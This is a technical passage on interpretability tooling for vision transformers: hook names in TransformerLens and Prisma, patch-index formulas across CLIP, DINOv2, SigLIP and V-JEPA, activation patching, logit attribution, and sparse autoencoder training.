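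### The alias layer, and one name for two tensors

TransformerBridge has a hook on each module's input and another on its output, so most of the new names are the module's path followed by `hook_in` or `hook_out`. An alias layer translates the old names. For example, comments in TransformerLens' source code show `blocks.0.hook_q` pointing to `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`.

Some old hook names work on a plain bridge, and `enable_compatibility_mode()` registers the full set. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, that call also folds and centers the weights by default, but passing `no_processing=True` prevents this.

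The structure page contains a more serious ambiguity. It lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. If $z$ is the stream entering the block, those are

$$\text{attn\_out} = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad \text{resid\_mid} = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)).$$

The attention output is what attention adds at a position, while the mid-block residual stream is everything accumulated there so far. In the alias table reproduced in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, `hook_attn_out` points to `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` points to `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the second layer norm. So `attn.hook_out` returns only the attention output, and the structure page's entry for the mid-block stream is wrong.

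Both tensors are n × 50 × 768, so their shapes won't reveal a mix-up. Subtracting the block's `hook_in` from `ln2.hook_in` will reveal one, because the difference should equal `attn.hook_out`, apart from rounding. In DINOv2, the difference should equal `attn.hook_out` times the layer-scaling vector, unless the adapter hooks the attention output after scaling.

Reading `ln2.hook_in` gives the right tensor, but replacing it may not have the same effect as replacing `hook_resid_mid` in the original TransformerLens. `hook_resid_mid` was on the residual stream itself, so a replacement affected both the MLP and the sum that follows it. Hugging Face's ViT block passes the stream to the layer norm and separately keeps it for the addition, so replacing the tensor at the layer norm's input should change only what the MLP receives. A researcher can test this by replacing the tensor with zeros. If the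 block's output still contains the old stream, the edit reached only the MLP.

The structure page also uses the name `hook_mlp_in` for two different tensors, one with the residual stream's width and the wider one inside the MLP. In compatibility mode, `hook_mlp_in` gives the residual stream before the layer norm, but only after the user enables that hook. The new `mlp.hook_in` gives the MLP module's input, which in a standard ViT comes after the layer norm.

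Some architectures have no tensor that matches an old hook name. In GPT-J and Pythia, attention and the MLP both read the residual stream at the start of the block, so there is no mid-block stream and TransformerLens omits the hook for it. An adapter can also redirect an alias, such as to a layer norm that follows attention. In AltUp blocks, which carry several versions of the stream at once, `hook_in` holds the whole stack while `hook_resid_pre` holds only the active version, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*.

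### From row and column to position

The patch convolution produces a grid of vectors, and the model flattens this grid row by row, from left to right and top to bottom. With rows and columns counted from zero and a grid $g$ patches wide, the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ has $r$ complete rows before it and $c$ patches to its left. That makes it number $rg + c$ in the flattened list. The model then places the class token in front, followed by any register tokens, which are further learned tokens that belong to no patch. With one class token and $R$ registers, the position is

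$$i = 1 + R + rg + c.$$

ViT-B/32 has no registers and $g = 7$, so the patch at row 3, column 4 is at position $1 + 0 + 21 + 4 = 26$. This patch covers pixel rows 96 to 127 and pixel columns 128 to 159. Subtracting 1 from the position and dividing by 7 recovers the patch, since $25 / 7$ has quotient 3 (the row) and remainder 4 (the column).

ViT-L/14 splits the same 224×224 image into a 16×16 grid, so it has 257 positions. Row 3, column 4 is at position $1 + 48 + 4 = 53$ and shows a different part of the image than in ViT-B/32, because the patches are smaller. The centre of the ViT-B/32 patch falls in row 8, column 10 of the new grid, at position 139. Reusing position 26 from ViT-B/32 would select row 1, column 9, a patch near the top edge.

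Pixel coordinates refer to the image that enters the network. Hugging Face's ViT image processor resizes a photograph to the expected size, and CLIP's standard preprocessing also crops the centre. A heat map drawn over the original photograph can therefore be misaligned even when every index is correct.

### Where an index silently points to the wrong token

The formula depends on how many tokens come before the patches, how wide the patch grid is, and whether there is a time dimension. Common models differ in all three.

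| Model and input | Tokens before the patches | Grid | Positions | Row 3, column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 224 pixels | class | 7 × 7 | 50 | 26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | class | 16 × 16 | 257 | 53 |
| DINOv2 with registers, 14-pixel patches, 224 pixels | class and 4 registers | 16 × 16 | 261 | 57 |
| SigLIP B/16, 224 pixels | none | 14 × 14 | 196 | 46 |
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | class | 24 × 24 | 577 | 77 |
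| V-JEPA, 16 frames, 224 pixels | none | 8 × 14 × 14 | 1,568 | 46 in the first time step |

Code written for CLIP ViT-L/14 reads the wrong positions when run on DINOv2 with registers. For row 3, column 4, it reads position 53, which in DINOv2 is row 3, column 0. Indexing by row and column returns registers in place of the first four patches and cannot return the last four. Reshaping everything after the class token into a 16×16 map raises a PyTorch error, because there are 260 vectors instead of 256. Averaging those vectors raises no error, but the average includes the registers. This matters because registers are meant to hold information about the whole image, which large ViTs otherwise tend to store in a few background patches with unusually long vectors.

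SigLIP has no class token, so requesting position 0 returns the top-left patch. Mistaking this patch for a class token is hard to detect from results alone. By the later blocks, attention has brought information from the whole image into the patch, so a classifier trained on it could still reach respectable accuracy. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that SigLIP has a class token that is slightly worse than CLIP's.

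V-JEPA has no class token either, and its positions also cover time. Each tubelet covers two frames, so 16 frames give 8 time steps of 196 positions. At time step $t$, the position is $196t + 14r + c$. The image formula, $1 + 14r + c$, gives a position in the first time step, one column too far right. An edit there that was meant to remove an object from a clip would affect one patch of the first two frames and leave the object in the other 14.

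The same ViT architecture can be used at different resolutions, which changes the patch grid. Hugging Face recommends fine-tuning ViT on images larger than 224×224, and puts the patch size and resolution in the checkpoint's name, as in `vit-base-patch16-224`. A 384-pixel version of that model has a grid 24 patches wide. Code that still assumes 14 will read position 47 for the patch at row 3, column 4 (counting from zero), but that position now holds the patch at row 1, column 22.

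A fixed table of position embeddings gives some protection against using patch indices from the wrong grid size, because the model can't accept a larger grid until somebody resizes the table. Rotary position embeddings remove this protection. They encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so no table limits the sequence length. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version and shows feature maps for inputs from 512×512 to 4096×4096 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, the grid grows from 32 to 256 patches wide across that range. The same network handles both grids, but a patch index computed for one is wrong for the other.

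Even a correct token index can lead to a wrong conclusion if the model doesn't compute its output from the class token. Some ViT classifiers average the patch tokens after the last block. Vis4D, a computer-vision library, has an option for this and uses the first token when the option is off. In a 12-block model that averages only the patches, replacing the class token in `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` has no effect on the scores. In CLIP, only the class token affects the output at that point. SigLIP pools all the patches through an attention layer with a learned query, so each patch can still affect the output.

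One test catches most of these indexing errors. Before block 0, no attention layer has moved information between positions, so changing the pixels of one patch should change exactly one position. In Prisma, for ViT-B/32:

```python
changed = images.clone()
changed[:, :, 96:128, 128:160] = 0

_, before = hooked_vit.run_with_cache(images)
_, after = hooked_vit.run_with_cache(changed)

name = "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"
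difference = (before[name] - after[name]).abs().amax(dim=(0, 2))
print((difference > 1e-4).nonzero())   # position 26
```

The test can't show which tokens the output depends on. To find out, the researcher can replace the class token after the last block, then the patch tokens, and see which replacement changes the scores.

### What the libraries handle

Each of these libraries can run any model it supports, even one with an unusual token layout, but they differ in how much they record about what kind of token is at each position.

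| Difference | Prisma | TransformerLens 3 | nnsight | saev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No class token | model setting | Hugging Face's code runs it; user adjusts indices | user adjusts indices | user sets a flag |
| Registers | user must check | user skips them | user skips them | no setting in the configuration |
| Changed grid | user recomputes indices | user recomputes indices | user recomputes indices | user enters the patch count |
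| Time dimension | runs video models; user computes indices | user computes indices | user computes indices | no video model family |
| Pooled output | user must check | Hugging Face's code computes it; user must check | model's code computes it; user must check | not relevant to recording |

Prisma's model configuration includes a switch for the class token, and its hooks return the whole sequence for the user to slice. Its code for training sparse autoencoders can also select tokens. The Hugging Face configuration file for one autoencoder trained on ViT-B/16 contains `cls_token_only` and `use_patches_only`, both off, and a `context_size` of 197, the full sequence. The file has no field for registers, so before using the patches-only option on a model that has them, a researcher should check that it drops the register tokens as well as the class token at position 0.

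TransformerBridge passes an image tensor directly to the Hugging Face model, whose code determines the token layout. The bridge's `get_token_position` function finds the position of a piece of text, but there is no equivalent function for a row and column of an image. According to TransformerLens, off-by-one errors in text usually come from the special token that the library puts at the start of a prompt. Forgetting the class token causes the same error with images. In models that combine images and text, the image tokens sit somewhere inside the text sequence, which adds a further offset.

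nnsight gives researchers the module's output tensor unchanged, so they have to calculate token positions themselves. For timm models, they can read the layout from the model. `num_prefix_tokens` is the number of tokens before the patches, so the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ (counting from zero) of a grid $g$ patches wide has index $i = \texttt{num\_prefix\_tokens} + rg + c$, with or without a class token or registers. The patch embedding stores the grid size.

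saev supports the CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE (masked autoencoder) families, and asks the user whether there is a class token and how many patches each image has. The defaults are yes and 256, which fit CLIP ViT-L/14, so a SigLIP user has to change the first and often the second. These numbers are easy to get wrong by hand. A note in saev's own documentation gives 224 patches per image for a ViT-L with 14-pixel patches, though the correct number is 256.

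### Class token, patches or everything

The tokens worth recording depend on the layer. At the input to block 0, CLIP's class token is the same for every image, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it would have nothing to learn. After the last block, the class token is the only one needed to explain CLIP's output. Finding features that respond to particular parts of an image requires the patch tokens.

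*Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), the paper behind saev, illustrates the second use. Its figures colour the patches where a learned feature is active, so a reader can see whether the feature responds to, say, an animal's head or the grass around it. These figures can't be made from the class token alone. If the indices were off by one, every highlight would move one patch sideways, and those at the end of a row would move to the next row.

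Recording every token also has drawbacks. In ViT-L/14, only one of the 257 tokens is the class token, so when a dictionary is trained on all of them, very little of its training data is the one vector that CLIP uses at the end. *A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries trained on all 257 positions of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Patches near the edge of the image seemed easier to reconstruct throughout training, a difference that a single average error would hide.

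The choice of which tokens to save often depends on storage. According to saev's documentation, saving all 197 vectors per image from one layer of ViT-B/16 takes an estimated 723 GB for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, in 32-bit precision. The class tokens alone would take about 3.7 GB. saev's `meanpool` option loads one vector per image, the average of its patches, but this loses the locations.

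Records for a dictionary must state which tokens it was trained on, because its input is 768 numbers wide in every case and it will accept a vector from any position. For one of Prisma's CLIP ViT-B/32 dictionaries, Hugging Face's *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* lists "CLS Token Only: True" and a context size of 1. Someone who overlooks those two lines can run the dictionary on all 50 positions and get feature activations for 49 patch tokens, which were not part of its training data.

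## Recording, changing and reading activations in Prisma

In a typical Prisma experiment, the researcher records the model's activations with `run_with_cache`, uses `run_with_hooks` to run the model again with one activation changed, and compares the two outputs.

Prisma's main demonstration of this loop is in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024), which uses a ViT that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Joseph and Nanda found that changing the output of a single attention head at the class token flips the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie".

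### The cat-dog patch, step by step

The experiment edits head 4 in layer 11, the last of twelve blocks, at `blocks.11.attn.hook_z`. This hook point holds each head's result before the attention output matrix. It has 64 numbers per head and position, or 38,400 in total for an image with 50 positions. The experiment changes only the 64 numbers for head 4 at position 0, the class token.

The following code does this with a second image as the source of the new values:

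```python
name = "blocks.11.attn.hook_z"
CAT, COLLIE = 281, 232          # ImageNet class numbers

_, donor = hooked_vit.run_with_cache(dog_image)
before = hooked_vit(cat_image)

def patch_head(z, hook):
    z[:, 0, 4] = donor[name][:, 0, 4]
    return z

after = hooked_vit.run_with_hooks(
    cat_image, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_head)]
)
for scores in (before, after):
    print((scores[0, CAT] - scores[0, COLLIE]).item())
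```

If the printed difference goes from positive to negative, the model now scores the collie higher. Joseph and Nanda describe their edit both as activation patching and as a "minimum ablation". An ablation usually replaces activations with zeros or an average over many images, and switching to either takes a one-line change to the code.

An edit this late in the network is easy to follow. The head's output matrix turns the 64 numbers into a 768-number change to the class token's residual stream, which then passes through only the block's MLP, the final layer norm and the classifier. No later attention layer can spread the change to other positions or return it to the class token through them. Joseph and Nanda also found that, in this head, the class token was collecting information from patches on the cat's ears and face.

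### How much one flip proves

The experiment shows that head 4's output at the class token can determine which of the two labels the model predicts for this image, but not that the head distinguishes cats from dogs in general.

One reason for caution is that the picture apparently contained both animals, so their scores may have been close before the edit. The open problems in the post include whether the head makes the same decision for "other images containing both cats and dogs". If the cat scored 10.2 and the collie 10.0, for example, any edit that shifted the difference by 0.3 toward the collie would flip the label. Reporting the score difference before and after the edit would show how large the effect was. Repeating the edit on the other 143 heads would show whether head 4 is special.

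Single heads usually matter little on average. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports how retrieval performance changed when each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B CLIP model was switched off in turn. Some ablations helped, but none raised mean recall by more than 1.2%. A head with a small average effect can still change the result in individual close cases, so head 4 may be fairly unimportant overall despite the cat-dog flip.

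Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of edit much more thoroughly in *Dyslexify*. They studied typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on an image makes CLIP classify the word instead of the object. They ranked heads by the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to patches with text, then set the heads' outputs at the class token to zero, one after another. They kept an ablation only if it improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a percentage point.

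The sets contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Removing these heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. The defence also worked on datasets of real-world attacks that were not used to choose the heads. This is good evidence that these heads carry written text to the class token. The cat-dog head has not been tested in a comparable way.

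Even a head that passed such a test would be only part of an explanation. For comparison, GPT-2 uses 26 heads in seven categories to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, a circuit covered in a TransformerLens tutorial. Joseph and Nanda list the full cat-dog circuit as an open problem.

### Direct logit attribution

Patching takes a new run of the model for every component, while direct logit attribution needs only one, because it splits a score from that run into contributions from layers and heads.

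The class token's final residual vector $r$ is a sum. In a twelve-block ViT with twelve heads per block, it has 169 terms: the starting vector, 144 head outputs, 12 attention output biases and 12 MLP outputs. Call them $u_1, \dots, u_{169}$. The model passes $r$ through the final layer norm, with scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and then computes the score of class $c$ from the classifier's weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$:

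$$\text{logit}_c = w_c \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma} + \beta\right) + b_c = \sum_{i=1}^{169} \frac{(w_c \odot \gamma)\cdot(u_i - \bar u_i)}{\sigma} \;+\; w_c \cdot \beta + b_c.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar u_i$ are the means of the entries of $r$ and $u_i$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $r$. Each term of the sum is one component's direct contribution to the score. To explain a choice between two classes, a researcher replaces $w_c$ with a difference such as $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{collie}}$, which cancels anything that raises both scores equally.

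The layer norm complicates this because $\sigma$ depends on all 169 terms. The method keeps $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the actual run. This makes the sum exact, but removing a component may not change the score by the value of its term. Suppose a score of 12 consists of 3 from one head and 9 from everything else, and $\sigma$ is 10. If removing the head lowers $\sigma$ to 9, the contribution from everything else grows from 9 to 10, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3.

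Direct attribution also leaves out the effects a head has through later layers. If a head in block 2 detects the cat's ears and a head in block 11 passes this information to the class token, the method attributes nearly all of the effect to the later head. Patching the early head would reveal its role.

In TransformerLens, whose interface Prisma follows, the calculation uses two cache methods. `decompose_resid()` returns the separate terms of the residual stream, and `apply_ln_to_stack()` applies the final layer norm to them with the recorded scale. In Joseph and Nanda's example, the model begins to separate the tabby cat and the collie from a banana at the eighth layer.

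A head's contribution can be split further, by the patch it came from. If $x_j$ is the normalized vector at position $j$ and $A^h_{0j}$ the weight with which the class token attends to it, head $h$ adds

$$a^h = \sum_{j} A^h_{0j}\,(x_j W_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h$$

to the class token. Putting each term of this sum through the formula above gives a heat map of the patches that raised or lowered the score through that head.

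### The emoji logit lens

Prisma's emoji logit lens treats every patch token as if it were the class token. It feeds each patch's vector at a given layer through the 1,000-class head and draws the highest-scoring class as an emoji over the patch. Joseph and Nanda do this without any extra training.

For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the last layer's map looks like a segmentation of the image. The lens labels the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet", although nobody trained the model to label individual patches. In other maps, it mislabels the middle of a green apple as "bagel" and a group of children as "abaya", a kind of robe. The lens can only assign labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and none of them is for children.

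The lens can also show how a prediction changes across layers. At `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre`, after nine of the twelve blocks, the prediction for the cat in the toilet is a dog, and one block later it is a cat. The classifier learned to work with vectors from the last block, and earlier blocks may represent the same information along different directions, so this change doesn't necessarily show that the model recognises an animal first and settles the species at the end. When a commenter remarked on how badly the lens works in early layers, Joseph replied that the results there "may be misleading" and suggested checking them with a tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to convert that layer's vectors into a form the classifier can use.

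### Does a class-token classifier work on patches?

The classifier was trained only on the class token. To test whether this matters, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied it to patch tokens on images from every class of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with labelled object outlines.

In the last block of ViT-B/32, the classifier ranked the image's correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens, compared with about 0.1% by chance, so it does work on patches. The lowest rate among the seven models tested, 52.09%, came from one that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. That model's classifier was trained on patches, though only through their average, so the lack of such training doesn't seem to be the main weakness of the lens.

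A bigger problem is that the maps don't separate objects from the background well. In the same model, the object's class ranked first for 71.91% of patches on the object and 56.24% of patches in the background. The map of the cat in the toilet may be unusually clean because "toilet" is also an ImageNet class, so the background patches had a good alternative to "cat".

Attention explains most of this. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, so a patch can't identify the class alone. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference, so the patches aren't simply copying the class token's prediction. When they deleted the object's patches from the input, 38.68% of the background patches still ranked its class first. For example, many patches can predict "zebra" from grass alone. An emoji on a patch shows which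 class its vector now points towards. That class can come from elsewhere in the image or from an object's usual surroundings.

Splitting the class token's score by source patch is a safer way to locate evidence because it applies the classifier only to the token it was trained on. Joseph and Nanda mention that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) split CLIP's output by location in a similar way and got better segmentation masks than earlier methods that needed no segmentation training.

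### The attention viewer and the toy models

Prisma also has an interactive viewer for attention heads. For a model with 32-pixel patches, it shows each head as a 50×50 grid with the flattened image along both axes, and links the cells to locations in the image.

Many heads in the first layer attend in geometric patterns. Joseph and Nanda named three of them the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. The last name presumably refers to stripes that repeat every seven positions, the width of the grid, because vertical neighbours are that far apart in the flattened sequence. The model must have learned this layout in training. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which uses a different method, similarly describes features for particular positions in the early layers of ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. Deeper layers combine these into more complex features,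 such as one for background at the bottom of the image.

The geometric patterns come from the attention scores before the softmax, which Joseph and Nanda note sometimes look clearer than the final weights. But only the weights determine how much information moves. A difference of 3 between two scores becomes a twentyfold difference between the weights, so a pattern that is obvious in the scores may have almost no effect.

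With 16-pixel patches, the viewer has to show 197 positions and 38,809 cells per attention head, which is too many to draw comfortably in a browser. The project therefore includes a small three-layer ViT with 32-pixel patches. Praneet Suresh trained this model, which chooses the right ImageNet class 22% of the time.

Yash Vadi trained two further sets of toy models with one to four layers. One set classifies ImageNet images using 16-pixel patches, and the other is trained to distinguish three simple shapes from dSprites, a synthetic dataset. Joseph gives their accuracies in *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*. For ImageNet, the figure in brackets is how often the right class was among the model's top five predictions.

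| Layers | ImageNet, attention and MLP | ImageNet, attention only | dSprites, attention and MLP | dSprites, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% (33%) | 11% (25%) | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 23% (44%) | 16% (34%) | 99.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 28% (51%) | 17% (35%) | 100% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 33% (56%) | 17% (36%) | 100% | 99.1% |

The two-layer dSprites model with MLPs looks like the best starting point for explaining a whole network, because it solves its task almost perfectly and has very few parts. The ImageNet models are less convincing substitutes for a full-size ViT, since even the largest misclassifies two out of three images. The versions without MLPs also gain almost nothing from a third and fourth layer. The toy models come with checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can study when a mechanism first appears.

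### Models without a classifier

The cache, the hooks and the attention viewer work on any model that Prisma can load. Direct logit attribution and the emoji lens need a classification head, which CLIP and DINO lack.

For CLIP, captions can take its place. Prisma supplies a matrix of text vectors, one for each ImageNet class. If $t_c$ is the text vector for class $c$, $W$ CLIP's 768×512 output projection and $\hat r$ the class token after the final layer norm, then

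$$\text{score}_c = \frac{(\hat r W)\cdot t_c}{\lVert \hat r W \rVert} = \frac{\hat r \cdot (W t_c)}{\lVert \hat r W \rVert}.$$

The vector $W t_c$ takes the place of the classifier weights $w_c$. The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest, but attribution has to hold it fixed, as it does $\sigma$. The vector for any other caption can be used the same way.

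For DINO, a researcher can use the weights of a small classifier trained on its output, but the classifier may rely on information that DINO itself does not use. For patching, it may be enough to measure how far the edit moves the output vector, or whether the edit moves it towards the donor image's output.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Automated circuit search tests the connections between components to find which ones feed which, something that testing heads one at a time can't show. Testing a connection requires changing what one component receives from another while every other recipient still gets the original. Prisma follows TransformerLens in having optional hooks on the inputs of attention and MLP layers (`hook_attn_in` and `hook_mlp_in`), where a researcher can subtract one sender's contribution and add a replacement for a single recipient. A hook on the sender's output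 would instead affect every recipient, because the residual stream carries the edit to all of them.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive circuit study so far to build on Prisma. It covers a ViT-B classifier and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, using Prisma's text matrix for the latter. For each class, the researchers took 128 correctly classified images and paired each with a copy in which an inpainting model had replaced the object with plausible background. Their method, Vi-CD, goes through the model's connections one by one and replaces each connection's activation with the one from the copy. If the score of the correct class hardly changes, the replacement is kept. The connections that still carry their original activations at the end form the circuit.

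To keep the search manageable, the researchers gave all heads in a block a shared input. In a network with twelve blocks of twelve heads, this leaves 2,041 connections instead of more than 11,000. On the ViT-B classifier, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of them, or about 200. Żukowska and colleagues used Prisma to adapt two faster methods from language research, but the better one needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

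The accuracy figure covers only images of the target class. A circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would score perfectly on zebras, so this measure alone doesn't show that the circuit can recognise them. The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Żukowska and colleagues also found circuits for typographic attacks and suppressed the direction associated with the text within those circuits. With large text on the image, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. When the text ran along the border, the defence reduced clean accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

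Repeated searches for the same class, on different samples of images, produced different circuits. Two such circuits shared 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either one. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that the model has several overlapping ways to recognise a zebra. The search itself could also cause some of the variation, because whether a connection seems dispensable depends on which ones the method has already removed.

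## Training sparse dictionaries on image activations

Patching and circuit search work with parts of the architecture, such as heads and MLP layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide finer units. Prisma can train SAEs and related dictionaries on image models, then insert them into the network for experiments.

### The basic autoencoder

Take the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32 after block 9. Each activation $x$ is a vector of 768 numbers. Prisma's released dictionaries for this model have 49,152 features, or 64 for every dimension. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions:

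$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $d_j$, column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $j$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. It doesn't determine which features are used, because 49,152 directions in a 768-dimensional space can combine to give any vector in many different ways. The second term, the L1 penalty, favours combinations that use few features. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0, the average number of active features per token, but makes the reconstruction worse.

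The network could lower this penalty without changing $\hat x$ by halving every $f_j$ and doubling every $d_j$. Two ways to prevent this are to keep every direction $d_j$ at length 1 or to multiply each $f_j$ in the penalty by the length of $d_j$. Since version 6, SAELens, a dictionary library that grew out of Joseph Bloom's code for language models, has always used the second method.

The two matrices hold about 75 million weights, not far short of the 88 million in the image encoder itself.

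### Top-K, JumpReLU and gated versions

The L1 penalty also makes active features too weak. If $x - b_{\text{dec}}$ is 5 times a direction of length 1, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives $f = 4.5$, although $f = 5$ would reconstruct the input perfectly and be equally sparse. Besides the ReLU version, Prisma implements three designs that address this problem. In what follows, $p_j$ is the encoder's output before the ReLU.

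A **Top-K** autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest $p_j$ and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty because the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$, but a patch of blank sky gets as many features as a patch of a crowded street. Batch Top-K, a later variant, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

**JumpReLU** gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_j$:

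$$f_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature above its threshold keeps its full value. Training can then penalize the number of active features instead of their size, but this count has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the threshold $\theta_j$ usually doesn't change it. The training code therefore substitutes an artificial gradient within a narrow band around the threshold. SAELens raised the default width of this band from 0.001 to 0.05 because the thresholds had responded too slowly.

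A **gated** autoencoder computes two numbers per feature. One determines whether the feature is active and the other how active it is:

$$f_j = \mathbf{1}[g_j > 0]\cdot \text{ReLU}(r_j).$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate $g_j$, so it doesn't shrink the magnitude $r_j$. An extra reconstruction term trains the gate, which would otherwise get no gradient from the reconstruction error.

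### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE on an MLP's output can identify the features in that output, but not how the MLP computed them. A transcoder learns to imitate the layer. If $u$ is the MLP's input,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(u) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

In block 9, the training pairs come from `blocks.9.ln2.hook_normalized` and `blocks.9.hook_mlp_out`. Each feature reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output. A researcher can therefore follow a feature through the MLP with two vectors instead of accounting for the original layer's 3,072 neurons.

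A crosscoder describes several layers with one shared set of features. For layers $\ell = 1, \dots, L$,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\, f - b^\ell_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_\ell \lVert d^\ell_j \rVert.$$

A crosscoder suits a residual stream because a feature written by block 3 often persists to block 10. Separate SAEs would learn that feature again in every layer, and researchers would have to match the copies. Crosscoders are large, however, and one that covers all twelve blocks with 49,152 features has about 900 million weights.

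### Prisma's pipeline

The researcher first chooses a model, a hook point, and whether to train on all tokens, only the class token or only the patches. Prisma then runs images through HookedViT and collects the activations in a buffer, or loads saved activations from disk. The buffer mixes activations from many images, because neighbouring patches of one photograph are alike and training on a batch full of them improves the dictionary little. One configuration for ViT-B/16 fills the buffer with 20 batches of 256 images.

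The activations can then be normalized, though this step is optional. If a layer's activations are twice as large, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ has half the effect. A common solution is to multiply all activations by one constant that brings their average length to $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. The ViT-B/16 configuration leaves normalization off, so a $\lambda$ that works for one layer may not work for the next. Libraries also differ on whether they sum or average the squared error over the 768 dimensions, so an L1 weight of 5 in SAELens' examples can't be compared directly with one of 0.0001 on a Prisma model card.

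During training, some features stop activating on any input. A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so a feature that is inactive on every image gets no gradient that could reactivate it. Prisma addresses this with ghost gradients. For features that have been inactive for a long time, it replaces the ReLU with an exponential function, which always has a gradient, and trains them to predict the part of $x$ that the active features failed to reconstruct.

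The ViT-B/16 configuration counts a feature as dead after it has not activated for 5,000 batches. The run lasts only about 12,000 batches, so ghost gradients can't begin until roughly 40% of the way through training. SAELens removed ghost gradients in version 6, along with several other options that Prisma's configurations still contain, such as the choice of starting value for $b_{\text{dec}}$. Prisma's trainer follows older practice, and somebody starting a new project in 2026 would do well to try Top-K before tuning ghost gradients.

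Evaluation covers sparsity (L0), the number of dead features, the share of activation variance the reconstruction captures, and the change in the model's own loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

### The released recipe, and where the model cards differ

According to the Prisma paper, the developers trained the released dictionaries on one pass through ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training images. They used batches of 4,096 activations, expanded each 768-dimensional activation to 49,152 features, and tried a range of learning rates and L1 weights.

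Training length differs between model cards. *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) lists ten epochs for a ReLU dictionary trained on all 50 tokens, with a learning rate of 0.0004 and an L1 weight of 0.0001. Ten may be the configured maximum rather than the number completed. A Hugging Face card for a dictionary trained only on class tokens lists 122,875,904 training images, or about 96 passes through ImageNet. That run took five hours.

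Repeating the data makes sense for class tokens because one epoch over them gives only 313 batches, which is very little training for 75 million weights. One epoch over all 50 tokens gives 64 million vectors, or about 15,600 batches. With 96 passes, the class-token run had about 30,000 batches, about twice as many as a single pass over all tokens. But each pass reuses the same 1.28 million vectors unless the images are cropped differently each time.

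The same card lists an L1 coefficient of 0.3 but an L1 loss of 0 and exactly 64 active features. A Top-K autoencoder with $k = 64$ would produce that loss and feature count, so the coefficient is presumably a leftover setting with no effect. For reproducing a particular dictionary, its configuration file is a better starting point than the paper's general recipe.

### Store the activations or compute them again?

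For ViT-B/32, saving every token from one layer in 32-bit precision takes

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 50 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 197 \text{ GB}.$$

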